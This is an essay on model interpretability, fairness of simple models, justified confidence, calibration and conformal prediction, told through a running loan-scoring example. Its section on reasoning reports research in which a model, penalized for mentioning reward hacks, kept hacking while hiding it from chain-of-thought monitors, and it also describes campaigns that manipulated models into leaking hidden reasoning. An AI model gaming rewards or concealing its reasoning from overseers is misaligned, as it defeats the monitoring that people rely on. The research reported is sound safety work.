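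A model can also fit past records better without predicting new cases better. De Laat (2017) explains in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that developers often train a model on about 80% of their data and watch its error on the rest. They stop training when that error starts to rise, because the model has begun to learn chance patterns in the training records. They may also grow a full decision tree and then cut branches that do not help with new cases, which makes the tree easier to read and more accurate.

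No theorem therefore shows that readable models must be less accurate on new applicants. Rudin argues that they are often just as accurate on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are easy to interpret, such as income. One of her reasons is that many different models usually fit such a table about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a readable one. Sokol and Flach agree that engineers are wrong to treat accuracy and explainability as inherently incompatible, and add that business opportunities may encourage companies to build opaque models. De Laat takes the tension more seriously, but would prefer understandable models even if they were somewhat less accurate.

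The pneumonia research fits Rudin's claim well, because Caruana and colleagues' readable additive model did slightly better than a random forest and a boosted ensemble. The original project lost some accuracy by choosing logistic regression, apparently because it had no better readable method.

Wong and colleagues found that Epic's boosted ensemble outperformed its older sepsis model. They did not compare the ensemble with a modern readable model trained on the same data, so their result does not show how much of the gain required an opaque model.

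Two medical examples don't establish how often Rudin is right. A lender can find out for its own data by training the best readable model and the best opaque model on the same records, then testing both on later borrowers. If the opaque model misclassified 800 of 10,000 borrowers and the readable one 830, the lender could weigh the 30 extra errors against the mistakes its staff might catch by reading the model. Some of those mistakes, like the asthma rule, would not show up in the test.

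Rudin's claim about structured data does not extend to images, sound or free text. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, so a list of weights for a million pixels would explain little even if the model were a simple sum. No readable model can write text or software as well as current language models. A lender could use a language model to count missed payments in an applicant's bank statements and then put the count into the loan formula. The formula would still be readable, but one of its inputs would come from a model that nobody can follow.

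### Simplicity and fairness

Readable models are easier to check for unfairness, but simplifying a model can also create a fairness problem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove two results about this. They assume the following:

- A decision-maker ranks applicants and approves those at the top. Each applicant has a list of features and belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D.
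- An applicant's true qualification depends only on the features. Two people with the same features are equally qualified, whichever group they belong to.
- A smaller share of group D has the features that go with high qualifications.
- A simple model divides applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the others. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, which is the cell's average qualification.
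- At least one cell contains people with different qualifications.

Short decision trees and models that ignore some of the available inputs fit this description. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency by the average qualification of the people approved, and equity by the share of them from group D.

In a small example, a lender can afford 20 loans and has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and D, all with the same income. People with savings have a 90% chance of repaying, and people without savings have a 60% chance. In group A, 60 people have savings, compared with 20 in group D. If the lender's model ignores savings, all 200 applicants get the same score of 72%, and the lender has to choose among them at random.

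| How the lender picks 20 borrowers | Expected share who repay | Expected share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores savings and group | 72% | 50% |
| Ignores savings but prefers group A | 78% | 0% |
| Picks people with savings, ignores group | 90% | 25% |
| Picks people with savings, group D first | 90% | 100% |

According to the first theorem, any simple rule has an alternative that is at least as efficient and equitable however many people the decision-maker approves, and strictly better on both measures for some number of approvals. In the example, the last row does better than the first. To prove the theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan look for a cell in which some members of group D are better qualified than the cell's average, or some members of group A are worse qualified. Moving those members of D up the ranking, or those members of A down, improves both measures. They mainly have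 to show that at least one such move is always possible.

The second theorem concerns the incentive to use group membership. Once the lender ignores savings, group membership helps predict repayment, because members of group A repay 78% of the time on average and members of group D 66%. A lender interested only in repayment would prefer group A. If the lender knew who had savings, this incentive would disappear, since a saver has a 90% chance of repaying in either group.

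The paper's title overstates its first theorem. The theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but that rule need not be the full model, and the improvement may be small. If a lender starts using savings but still ignores group, it moves from the first row of the table to the third. More borrowers repay, but group D's share of the loans falls from 50% to 25%. The rule in the last row avoids this drop by ranking savers from group D above equally qualified savers from group A, which may be illegal.

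Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a case from hiring that resembles their second result. Some US localities stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records, partly to help applicants who had them. A large field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks then grew significantly. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

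Both results are theorems, so avoiding them requires changing their conditions. The lender in the example could add savings to its formula, which would still be readable with three inputs. It could also forbid the use of group membership, but the incentive to use it would remain. The theorems do not apply where the same feature means different things in different groups, such as when one group's payments are often recorded late. They also do not cover readable models that do not divide people into cells, such as a weighted sum of all the inputs. An opaque model can have the same problem if its developer leaves out information to save money.

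### Openness, privacy and copying

An explanation that helps an applicant may also help someone copy the model. Suppose the refusal letter gives the score of 57, the attributions of −5 for income and −6 for missed payments, and the averages behind them (60 thousand and one missed payment). Someone who knew that the model was a weighted sum could work out all three parameters:

- Weight for income: −5 ÷ (50 − 60) = 0.5
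- Weight for missed payments: −6 ÷ (4 − 1) = −2
- Starting value: 57 − 25 + 8 = 40

A competitor can copy a neural network by collecting many of its outputs and training its own model to reproduce them. Explanations of those outputs can make each example more informative.

Explanations can also reveal information about the people in the training data. A tool that shows loan officers similar past customers reveals actual records, and removing names may not protect the only person in a town with a certain income and payment history. Information can leak indirectly too. Models often fit their training records more closely than new ones, so an unusually confident output can suggest that someone's record was in the training data. If the lender had trained its model on people in debt counseling, that output would also suggest that the person had been in counseling.

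De Laat starts from the position that organizations should publish everything about their models, then considers the objections. He finds them weak in the case of restaurant rankings, which add up customers' ratings. A restaurant that knows cleanliness counts has a reason to become cleaner, so publishing the formula does some good. A loan applicant, however, may be able to improve an input without becoming more likely to repay. De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should normally get full access to models that make such predictions.

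Any informative explanation leaks something, but how much depends on what an organization discloses and to whom. A lender can show applicants their own recorded figures without exposing anyone else's. An examiner can see the full model under a duty of confidentiality, an arrangement courts sometimes use for trade secrets.

#### Restrictions on language models' reasoning

Copying has become a major concern for companies that sell language models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an unauthorized attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. It began by early July. The people behind it manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking into the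 company's systems.

Some restrictions on access to reasoning began for reasons other than preventing copying. In 2025, Google began showing Gemini users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. When developers objected, a Google product manager replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few app users read the reasoning, VentureBeat reported. He also presented the summaries as a first step towards giving developers access to reasoning through Google's API, where they had previously had none.

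By late 2026, companies were openly citing distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting the exact text of a model's reasoning. According to O'Shei's summary of OpenAI's experiments, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), student models trained on exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

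OpenAI also changed its API to drop any reasoning that came after a message the user edits, so that nobody can reframe the conversation and ask the model to repeat its reasoning. Other software checks whether the model leaks its reasoning through the instructions it sends to outside tools.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to trace what went wrong in complicated automated work. He admits that the reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that a process is going wrong. The earlier experiments with hints support him, since models often acknowledged a hint only in their reasoning.

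This conflict arises from current business practice and because the reasoning is valuable to competitors. Companies could partly resolve it by giving the raw reasoning to outside evaluators, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce for a handful of models. That resembles de Laat's proposal for oversight bodies, but it does not help a customer who needs to know why an automated task failed.

### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

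A developer who dislikes what appears in a model's reasoning can penalize it in training. The reasoning may then look better because the model leaves things out. Google saw this happen in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

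The shortcuts were reward hacks, which are ways to get a high score in training without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might alter a test so that a faulty program passes it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- The frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%.
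- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking much less. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start and, if the 26% increase is a fair measure, 126 by the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. That is a fall of only about a tenth in mentioned hacks, so most of the 61% drop must have come from the model using fewer hacking terms when it did discuss a hack.

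Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. The effect was measured under one kind of training, in a small run that was not part of any production model, so its size may differ elsewhere. A developer can avoid this particular pressure by not penalizing the reasoning.

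#### Why a better score can hide a worse property

Before the penalty, the number of hacking terms was a useful indicator because the model usually mentioned its hacks. Roughly,

number of mentions = number of hacks × average mentions per hack

Penalizing a model for mentioning hacks can lead it to hack less, as the developer wants, but it also rewards the model for hacking just as often and writing less about it. If writing less about hacks is easier to learn, the score can improve while the model's behavior gets worse and becomes harder to detect.

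The same thing can happen without training a neural network. A lender that measures transparency by the number of inputs could improve its score by replacing ten familiar inputs with a single secret "risk index." If the lender instead chooses explanations that loan officers find convincing, the explanations may become more plausible but less faithful to the model. The remedy is to check the property in a second way that the developer has not used to select or train the model. Google could detect the silent hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

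#### Keeping reasoning useful

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor models through their reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Avoiding direct penalties on the reasoning may not be enough to preserve this ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect indicators: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Better initial training on text and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text from other models could increase the second.

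OpenAI calls these indicators imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily use that control to hide anything, but developers can easily miss the ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, but the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

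Researchers are also trying to train models towards more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards mutual information between the reasoning and the output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

mutual information = uncertainty before reading the reasoning − uncertainty after reading it

If a model approves half of all loan applications, someone who has not read its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about each decision. If reading the reasoning made each decision 90% predictable, about 0.47 bits would remain, so the mutual information between the reasoning and the decision would be about 0.53 bits. The method doesn't need a monitor that looks for bad behavior, so the model gets no direct reward for deceiving one.

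The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on artificial documents. The method improved monitoring of all three. In models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

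These results are promising, but mutual information is another indirect measure. A loan model that wrote "I will refuse this application" before every refusal would make its decisions perfectly predictable without giving any reason for them. Developers who use the method would still need to change the applicant's income or payment record and check whether the decision changes as the model's reasoning implies.

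## Why an explanation does not by itself justify confidence

Even if a model's written reasoning perfectly described how it reached its decisions, those decisions could still be wrong. Justifying confidence in them requires evidence that they are correct. In lending, that evidence comes from whether borrowers repay their loans.

### The argument and a loan trial

The argument for keeping explanation and confidence apart has three premises:

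1. An explanation of an output is an account of how the model produced it.
2. People are entitled to confidence in an output only as far as they have good evidence that it is correct.
3. A faithful explanation can exist whether the output is correct or not.

It follows that a faithful explanation does not by itself entitle anyone to be confident in an output.

The loan formula illustrates the third premise. Suppose the lender wants to lend to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and set the cut-off at 60 because it believed that people with lower scores were less likely to repay than that. Refusing the applicant who scored 57 is correct only if such applicants have less than an 80% chance of repaying. The lender would normally never find out, because it does not lend to the people it refuses. So it runs a trial, lending to 200 applicants with scores from 55 to 59, and 170 of them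 (85%) repay.

The explanation of the refusal is still exact. The applicant scored 40 + 25 − 8 = 57, and the lender requires 60. But by its own standard, the lender should have approved the loan. A trial of 200 people leaves some doubt about the true repayment rate, but the best estimate is above 80%, and the explanation contains no evidence against that estimate. If only 120 of the 200 had repaid, the lender would have been right to refuse, and its explanation would have been the same.

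Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the point more precise. For any piece of evidence *E*,

odds of being correct after learning *E* = odds before × P(*E* if correct) ÷ P(*E* if incorrect)

The lender can always explain a refusal faithfully, whether or not the refusal was correct, because it can do the sum for any applicant. Its ability to explain the refusal therefore doesn't change the odds that the refusal was correct. The content of the explanation can change those odds, but only for someone who knows something else as well. An applicant who reads "four missed payments" but remembers missing two has good evidence of a mistake, and part of that evidence is the applicant's memory.

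In some fields, an account of how someone reached a result can also be good evidence for it. A reader who checks each step of a mathematical proof can see that the conclusion follows. The steps of the loan calculation are valid too, but they show only that the formula gives 57, not whether people who score 57 repay their loans.

People can also have good evidence for an output that they cannot explain. Suppose the lender tests its ensemble of several hundred trees by lending to every applicant for a while. Of the 1,000 people the ensemble would have approved, 940 repay, and of the 500 it would have refused, 300 repay. The lender now has good reason to rely on the ensemble for similar applicants, even though the ensemble is opaque. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) mentions a scientific example, AlphaFold, which can predict a protein's structure with atomic accuracy even when no similar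 structure is known.

### Justification in expert systems

Researchers encountered this distinction decades ago in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. One such program, built at MIT in the 1970s, advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not much above the effective one. In 1979, William Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, and one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

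The program could answer questions about its method by translating its code into English, but it could not explain why the method was reasonable. Its designers had used medical knowledge to write the rules without storing that knowledge in the program. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

His solution was to have another program write the adviser. That program started from general goals, drew on separate stores of medical facts and methods for using them, and recorded how it combined the two. One of these facts was that a high level of calcium in the blood makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis has the same effect, and the two together can cause a dangerous rhythm. With this record, the system could report that it had lowered the dose and also give the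 medical reason.

Swartout calls this a justification, and it goes further than describing the calculation. But a good medical reason for reducing a dose does not show that the program reduced it by the right amount. The editors who introduced his chapter *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* note that the digitalis adviser had performed excellently, but that was a separate finding. A program with equally sensible reasons could have performed badly. Similarly, the lender could give a sensible reason for subtracting points for missed payments, but its cut-off would still be too high.

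In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed 20 practicing auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: a trace of the system's steps, a justification of those steps, and a description of its overall strategy. Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes towards the system most. This is evidence about acceptance, and Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in fields where people cannot easily check whether a decision is correct. In those fields, a persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion could do a lot of harm.

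Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, tested something closer to justified confidence. They used knowledge of the subject to generate plain-language justifications for people without machine learning expertise, and found that these significantly helped people judge correctly whether a prediction was accurate. This fits the argument above, since the justifications added knowledge that an account of the model alone would lack. By then the distinction was familiar enough to appear in the title of a survey, Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017).

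### Relying on a good record

A good record might justify confidence even if explanations do not. This is the central idea of reliabilism, which Krishnan used in her argument against interpretability. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated it with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from an unreliable machine, makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, and the drinker does not need to know how the machine works.

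Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted this view to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Under their version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a result if it came from a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

Goldman's version does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think scientists need reasons to believe that it is. For example, a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of households. If the random number generator is faulty, the results are worthless, so researchers need reasons to trust the generator. If they test it, they then need reasons to trust the test. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

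They name four sources of such reasons:

- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks its results against measurements.
- Robustness analysis checks whether different models of the same thing agree.
- A history of successes and failures shows which methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge also counts, though it is a weaker source because one expert's judgment may be idiosyncratic.

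Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. In their example, an opaque system calculates chemotherapy doses, and hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma also argue that post hoc explanations leave trust in need of justification. If a second program explains the first, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque.

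This objection is weaker than it looks. Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without understanding every step of the method that produced it, much as they can test a dose calculator. Some explanations, such as the sum behind the score of 57, need no second program. Durán and Jongsma themselves list transparency among the things that can help establish reliability.

#### More than a score on a test

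Some reliabilists think a high test score is not enough to justify confidence in a model's results. Durán says reliability is a tendency to give correct outputs across a suitable range of cases, and a good track record is only one sign of it. Other signs include how well the model's categories fit established science and whether other researchers can replicate its results.

Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos, including roughly 1,120 of people without convictions. The network's AUC was 0.954, close to a perfect 1. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that the network's results could not justify anyone in believing that a person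 is a criminal. Whether a person counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no information about either.

The test was also a poor guide to how the network would perform elsewhere. About 39% of the photos showed people who were wanted or had convictions. If the network classified 95% of each group correctly, more than 90% of the people it flagged would have belonged to the criminal group. But among 10,000 people of whom only 100 belonged to that group, it would flag 95 of them along with 495 others, so only 16% of its flags would be right. Someone who judges a model only by its past results could also reject the network, because those results come from conditions unlike those in which anyone would use it.

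Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, is more doubtful about test results. He writes that success on held-out examples usually falls short of the standards of justification in most scientific disciplines. He thinks a network's opacity is a problem when scientists present its output as a finding in its own right, but not when they use the output only to decide what to investigate and then justify the finding in another way.

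He illustrates this with research on mathematical knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between certain geometric properties of a knot and a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured which inputs mattered most to the network, narrowed the geometry down to three quantities and formed a conjecture about them. The network's accuracy gave them a reason to look for a proof but was not part of the proof. Similarly, a lender can treat a surprising pattern from a model as a reason to run a trial.

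### When a good record is not enough

Testing a model on known cases gives a good estimate of how often it will be wrong, provided the test is large enough and the cases the model is later used on come from the same distribution. Huang and Grote point out that, on this approach, it makes no difference whether anyone understands the model. The main objections concern situations where the later cases differ from the test cases, or where nobody can tell whether they do.

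#### Changed conditions

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes software that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. In one zip code, a toxic factory has made severe cancer more common, so the software correctly treats doubtful scans from there as serious. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the software may keep treating those scans as serious. Surgeons then remove tumors that would never have become dangerous, and the mistake is hard to notice because nobody sees what would have happened without surgery. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized trials could reveal it.

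They also distinguish many algorithms from aspirin, which doctors used for many years before anyone understood it. They argue that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information.

A reliabilist can accept most of this. A randomized trial is evidence about outcomes, so it can be added to the list of reasons for trusting a model. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, say that their list was never meant to be complete and suggest measures of a model's uncertainty as another possible addition. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in only one place. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, its recommendations often differed from those of local doctors. These differences are a good reason not to assume that its American record applied there, though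 they do not prove that the software was wrong.

An explanation could still have helped in the factory case. Someone who saw that the software used the zip code and knew that the factory had closed could have suspected a problem before any trial.

#### Accidental correlations

A model can also predict well for a bad reason. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-back images, but post hoc explanations showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label a patient's left or right side. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers had predictive value only because the positive and negative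 images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

The test at new hospitals established that the networks were unreliable, and the explanations helped to show why. But the explanations showed the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung. A reader had to know something about X-rays to see that the cloudy areas were a sign of disease and the markers were not.

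#### The single case

The applicant who scored 57 wants to know about one decision. As Huang and Grote put it, if a model is right about 95% of people, someone who contests its output has to argue that they probably belong to the other 5%. The model's track record cannot show whether they do, because it is the same for everyone.

The loan trial has this limitation too. Suppose 40 of the 200 borrowers had missed four or more payments, and only 26 of them repaid, compared with 144 of the other 160. The repayment rate is 85% for everyone in the trial but 65% for people with four or more missed payments. If the applicant's record is correct, the refusal now looks right. An even smaller group, such as people who missed four payments during one illness, might repay 90% of the time, but the trial may include only two or three of them.

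An explanation can help the lender choose which group to look at, since it shows that the four missed payments lowered the score by eight points. It doesn't include how often people in that group repay, so the lender has to learn that from outcomes, or from knowledge of what happened to this applicant. A lender deciding a single case therefore has good reason to want more information than an overall record provides, and an explanation supplies only some of it.

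### Explanations as a way to find faults

In *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024), Biecek and Samek argue that researchers have mixed up two uses of explanations. Some explanations are meant to help a customer or patient trust or challenge a decision, and these have to be simple. Others help developers and auditors find a model's faults, and these can be as complicated as necessary but have to be faithful. Biecek and Samek think research has neglected the second use.

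They apply this to Rudin's criticism of post hoc explanations. They agree that an explanation can hide a bad model's faults from its users, but they think her argument does not count against developers using explanations to look for those faults. They also warn against judging an explanation method by whether it highlights what an expert would look at. If it fails to highlight the tumor in a scan, the method may be at fault, or the model may be ignoring the tumor.

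Finding a fault is a clear reason to lower confidence in a model. Confidence can rise when a search finds no fault, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a lender thinks there is an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) that its model has no serious fault, and its reviewers study the explanations and find nothing wrong. If such reviews catch 60% of faulty models and never raise a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule the odds rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, to 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. If the reviews catch just 10% of faulty models, the probability rises only to 82%.

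The lender cannot tell from the explanations which of these rates is right. To find out, it would have to plant faults in some models and count how many the reviewers found. Huang and Grote report that some philosophers therefore see explanations as a sanity check, and think there are more efficient ways to prevent failures, such as preparing the data better and detecting inputs unlike those in training.

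### Believing an output and acting on it

Huang and Grote separate epistemic justification, which concerns whether a model's outputs are reliable, from moral justification, which includes whether using the model is fair and legitimate and how it affects people's well-being. They regard epistemic justification as a likely prerequisite for moral justification, because an unreliable model will almost inevitably treat people unfairly. But reliability is not enough, since a lender's model could predict repayment accurately by using applicants' religion, and the lender would still have no right to use the model.

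Both kinds of justification concern using the model for everyone. Huang and Grote hold the organizations that build and use the model responsible for establishing its reliability. Ordinary applicants lack the training to evaluate a model's error rates, but they are entitled to an assurance that experts have done so properly.

Durán and Jongsma make the related point that reliable evidence about a risk does not settle how much risk to accept. Their example is software that predicts sepsis in premature babies. When the software reports a raised risk, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both doctors may believe the prediction and be putting safety first.

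The loan trial supports the claim that 85% of these applicants repay, but it does not show that the lender should require 80%. That requirement is a judgment about profit, risk and whom the lender wants to serve. Véliz and colleagues add that a model can hide such judgments. If an opaque system recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient may not be able to tell whether it gave more weight to a longer life or to less pain. A record of accurate predictions would not reveal this, so an account of how the system reached its recommendation could matter morally even when the system is reliable.

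### What a reliable model reveals about the world

Scientists often want more from a model than predictions. They explain a model of a disease, for instance, in the hope of learning how the disease works. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation cannot justify such a conclusion on its own. They describe a chain:

world *f* ← model *h* ← explanation *g*

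The model *h* approximates the real process *f*, and the explanation *g* approximates the model. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures how well the model's inner workings match those of the world.

Suppose the number of cells in a dish doubles every hour because each cell splits in two. One program simulates every split, and another looks up the next number in a table. Both predict the number of cells perfectly, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, but only the first program's explanation also describes what the cells do. Both programs get the same scores for reliability and faithfulness, so a scientist who had only those scores would have to guess which explanation to believe.

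#### A correlation that never breaks

Oh and Jin think the same problem can arise with real data. Hospitals may position sick patients differently from healthy ones when they take X-rays. If every hospital does this, a model that detects the position will make the same predictions on existing images as one that detects the disease, so testing on those images cannot distinguish the two models. Adding images from more hospitals does not help if those hospitals follow the same practice.

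A sick patient positioned like a healthy person could show whether the model relies on signs of disease or on positioning. Researchers would have to create such a case by altering an image, or find one in a ward where staff position all patients the same way. To do either, they would already need to know something about the disease or the hospital. The explanation would help them decide what to change.

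Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would describe the world correctly if developers built the right structure into the model, for example by allowing it to use only known causes of a disease. But they point out that the developers supplied that structure themselves. The model's reliability and the explanation's faithfulness did not establish it. Such a constraint also covers only the parts the developers specified, and the model may carry out each step in a way that has no counterpart in the disease.

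They conclude that explanations of reliable models can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to support with existing theory, experiments or other outside evidence. This seems right, but reliability still matters to such hypotheses. A model that keeps predicting well when conditions change is less likely to depend on an accidental local feature, like the markers on the X-rays. But if two models both predict perfectly, their records give no reason to prefer one over the other.

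#### What remains for prediction

Oh and Jin say that their argument does not apply to prediction. If a model has predicted well across the relevant population, people can be justified in believing that its next output is about right without knowing why. A biologist could use either program to forecast the number of cells.

The loan formula can predict repayment well without showing how to prevent defaults. Suppose irregular incomes cause people both to miss payments and to default, but missed payments do not themselves cause defaults. The formula could still predict well, and "each missed payment lowers the score by two points" would still be a faithful explanation. But if the lender concluded that missed payments cause defaults and began sending reminders, fewer people might miss a payment while just as many defaulted. The reminders would also change how missed payments relate to default,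 so the lender would have to test the formula's predictions again.

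## How confidence in a result can be justified

In the loan trial, 85% of applicants with scores from 55 to 59 repaid. The lender could report 85% as its confidence that the next applicant in that range will repay, and later repayments would show whether the figure was right. Other methods give a set of possible answers instead of one, or let a model decline to answer. If someone can check the output directly, no confidence figure is needed. People can use all of these approaches with an opaque model, but each relies on assumptions that can fail.

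### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that no model achieves this perfectly in practice. Researchers therefore measure how far a model falls short, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

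ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are correct.

- 90% bin: accuracy is 40/50 = 0.80, so the gap is 0.10.
- 60% bin: accuracy is 30/50 = 0.60, so the gap is 0.
- ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

This model is overconfident in the answers that people are most likely to rely on, and the average calibration error makes the problem look smaller than it is. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that the maximum calibration error, which is 0.10 here, may matter more in risk-averse uses.

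The result also depends on the bins, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition was somewhat ambiguous about how to form them. If 35 of the answers at 60% confidence had been correct, the model would have been 10 points underconfident in that bin and 10 points overconfident in the other, for an ECE of 0.10. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero.

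ECE is noisy when the test is small. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 50 answers at each of these two levels would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average by chance, so an ECE of 0.05 is weak evidence of a problem. The 40 correct answers out of 50 are better evidence, because a model that was really right 90% of the time would get 40 or fewer right in only about one test in 40.

#### Calibrated but uninformative

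A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is the same for the wrong answers as for the right ones.

Confidence can also be badly calibrated but still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, its ECE would be 0.43, which is very poor, but anyone who noticed the pattern could separate the two groups perfectly. A useful confidence figure has to be calibrated and vary with whether the answer is correct.

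*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of image classifiers were both accurate and well calibrated, although it focused on each model's confidence in its top answer and not in all the alternatives.

The lender's 85% is calibrated for the 200 borrowers in the trial because it is their overall repayment rate, but it doesn't show the lower rate among those with four or more missed payments.

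### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. It works with any model. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2002, according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025). Suppose the lender wants to use it with an ensemble that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying:

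1. The lender randomly splits its past records in two. It trains the ensemble on one part and keeps the other, which has 99 borrowers, for calibration.
2. It gives each of the 99 borrowers a score for how badly the ensemble's prediction fitted what happened. A simple score is one minus the probability that the ensemble gave to the actual outcome. If the ensemble gave someone a 92% chance of repaying, the score is 0.08 if they repaid and 0.92 if they defaulted.
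3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. For *n* calibration cases and a target error rate α, the rule is to take the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new applicant, it includes every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.75, the set includes every outcome that the ensemble gives at least a 25% chance. An applicant with a 92% chance of repaying gets the set {repay}. An applicant with a 60% chance gets {repay, default}, so the lender cannot rule out either outcome at this error rate.

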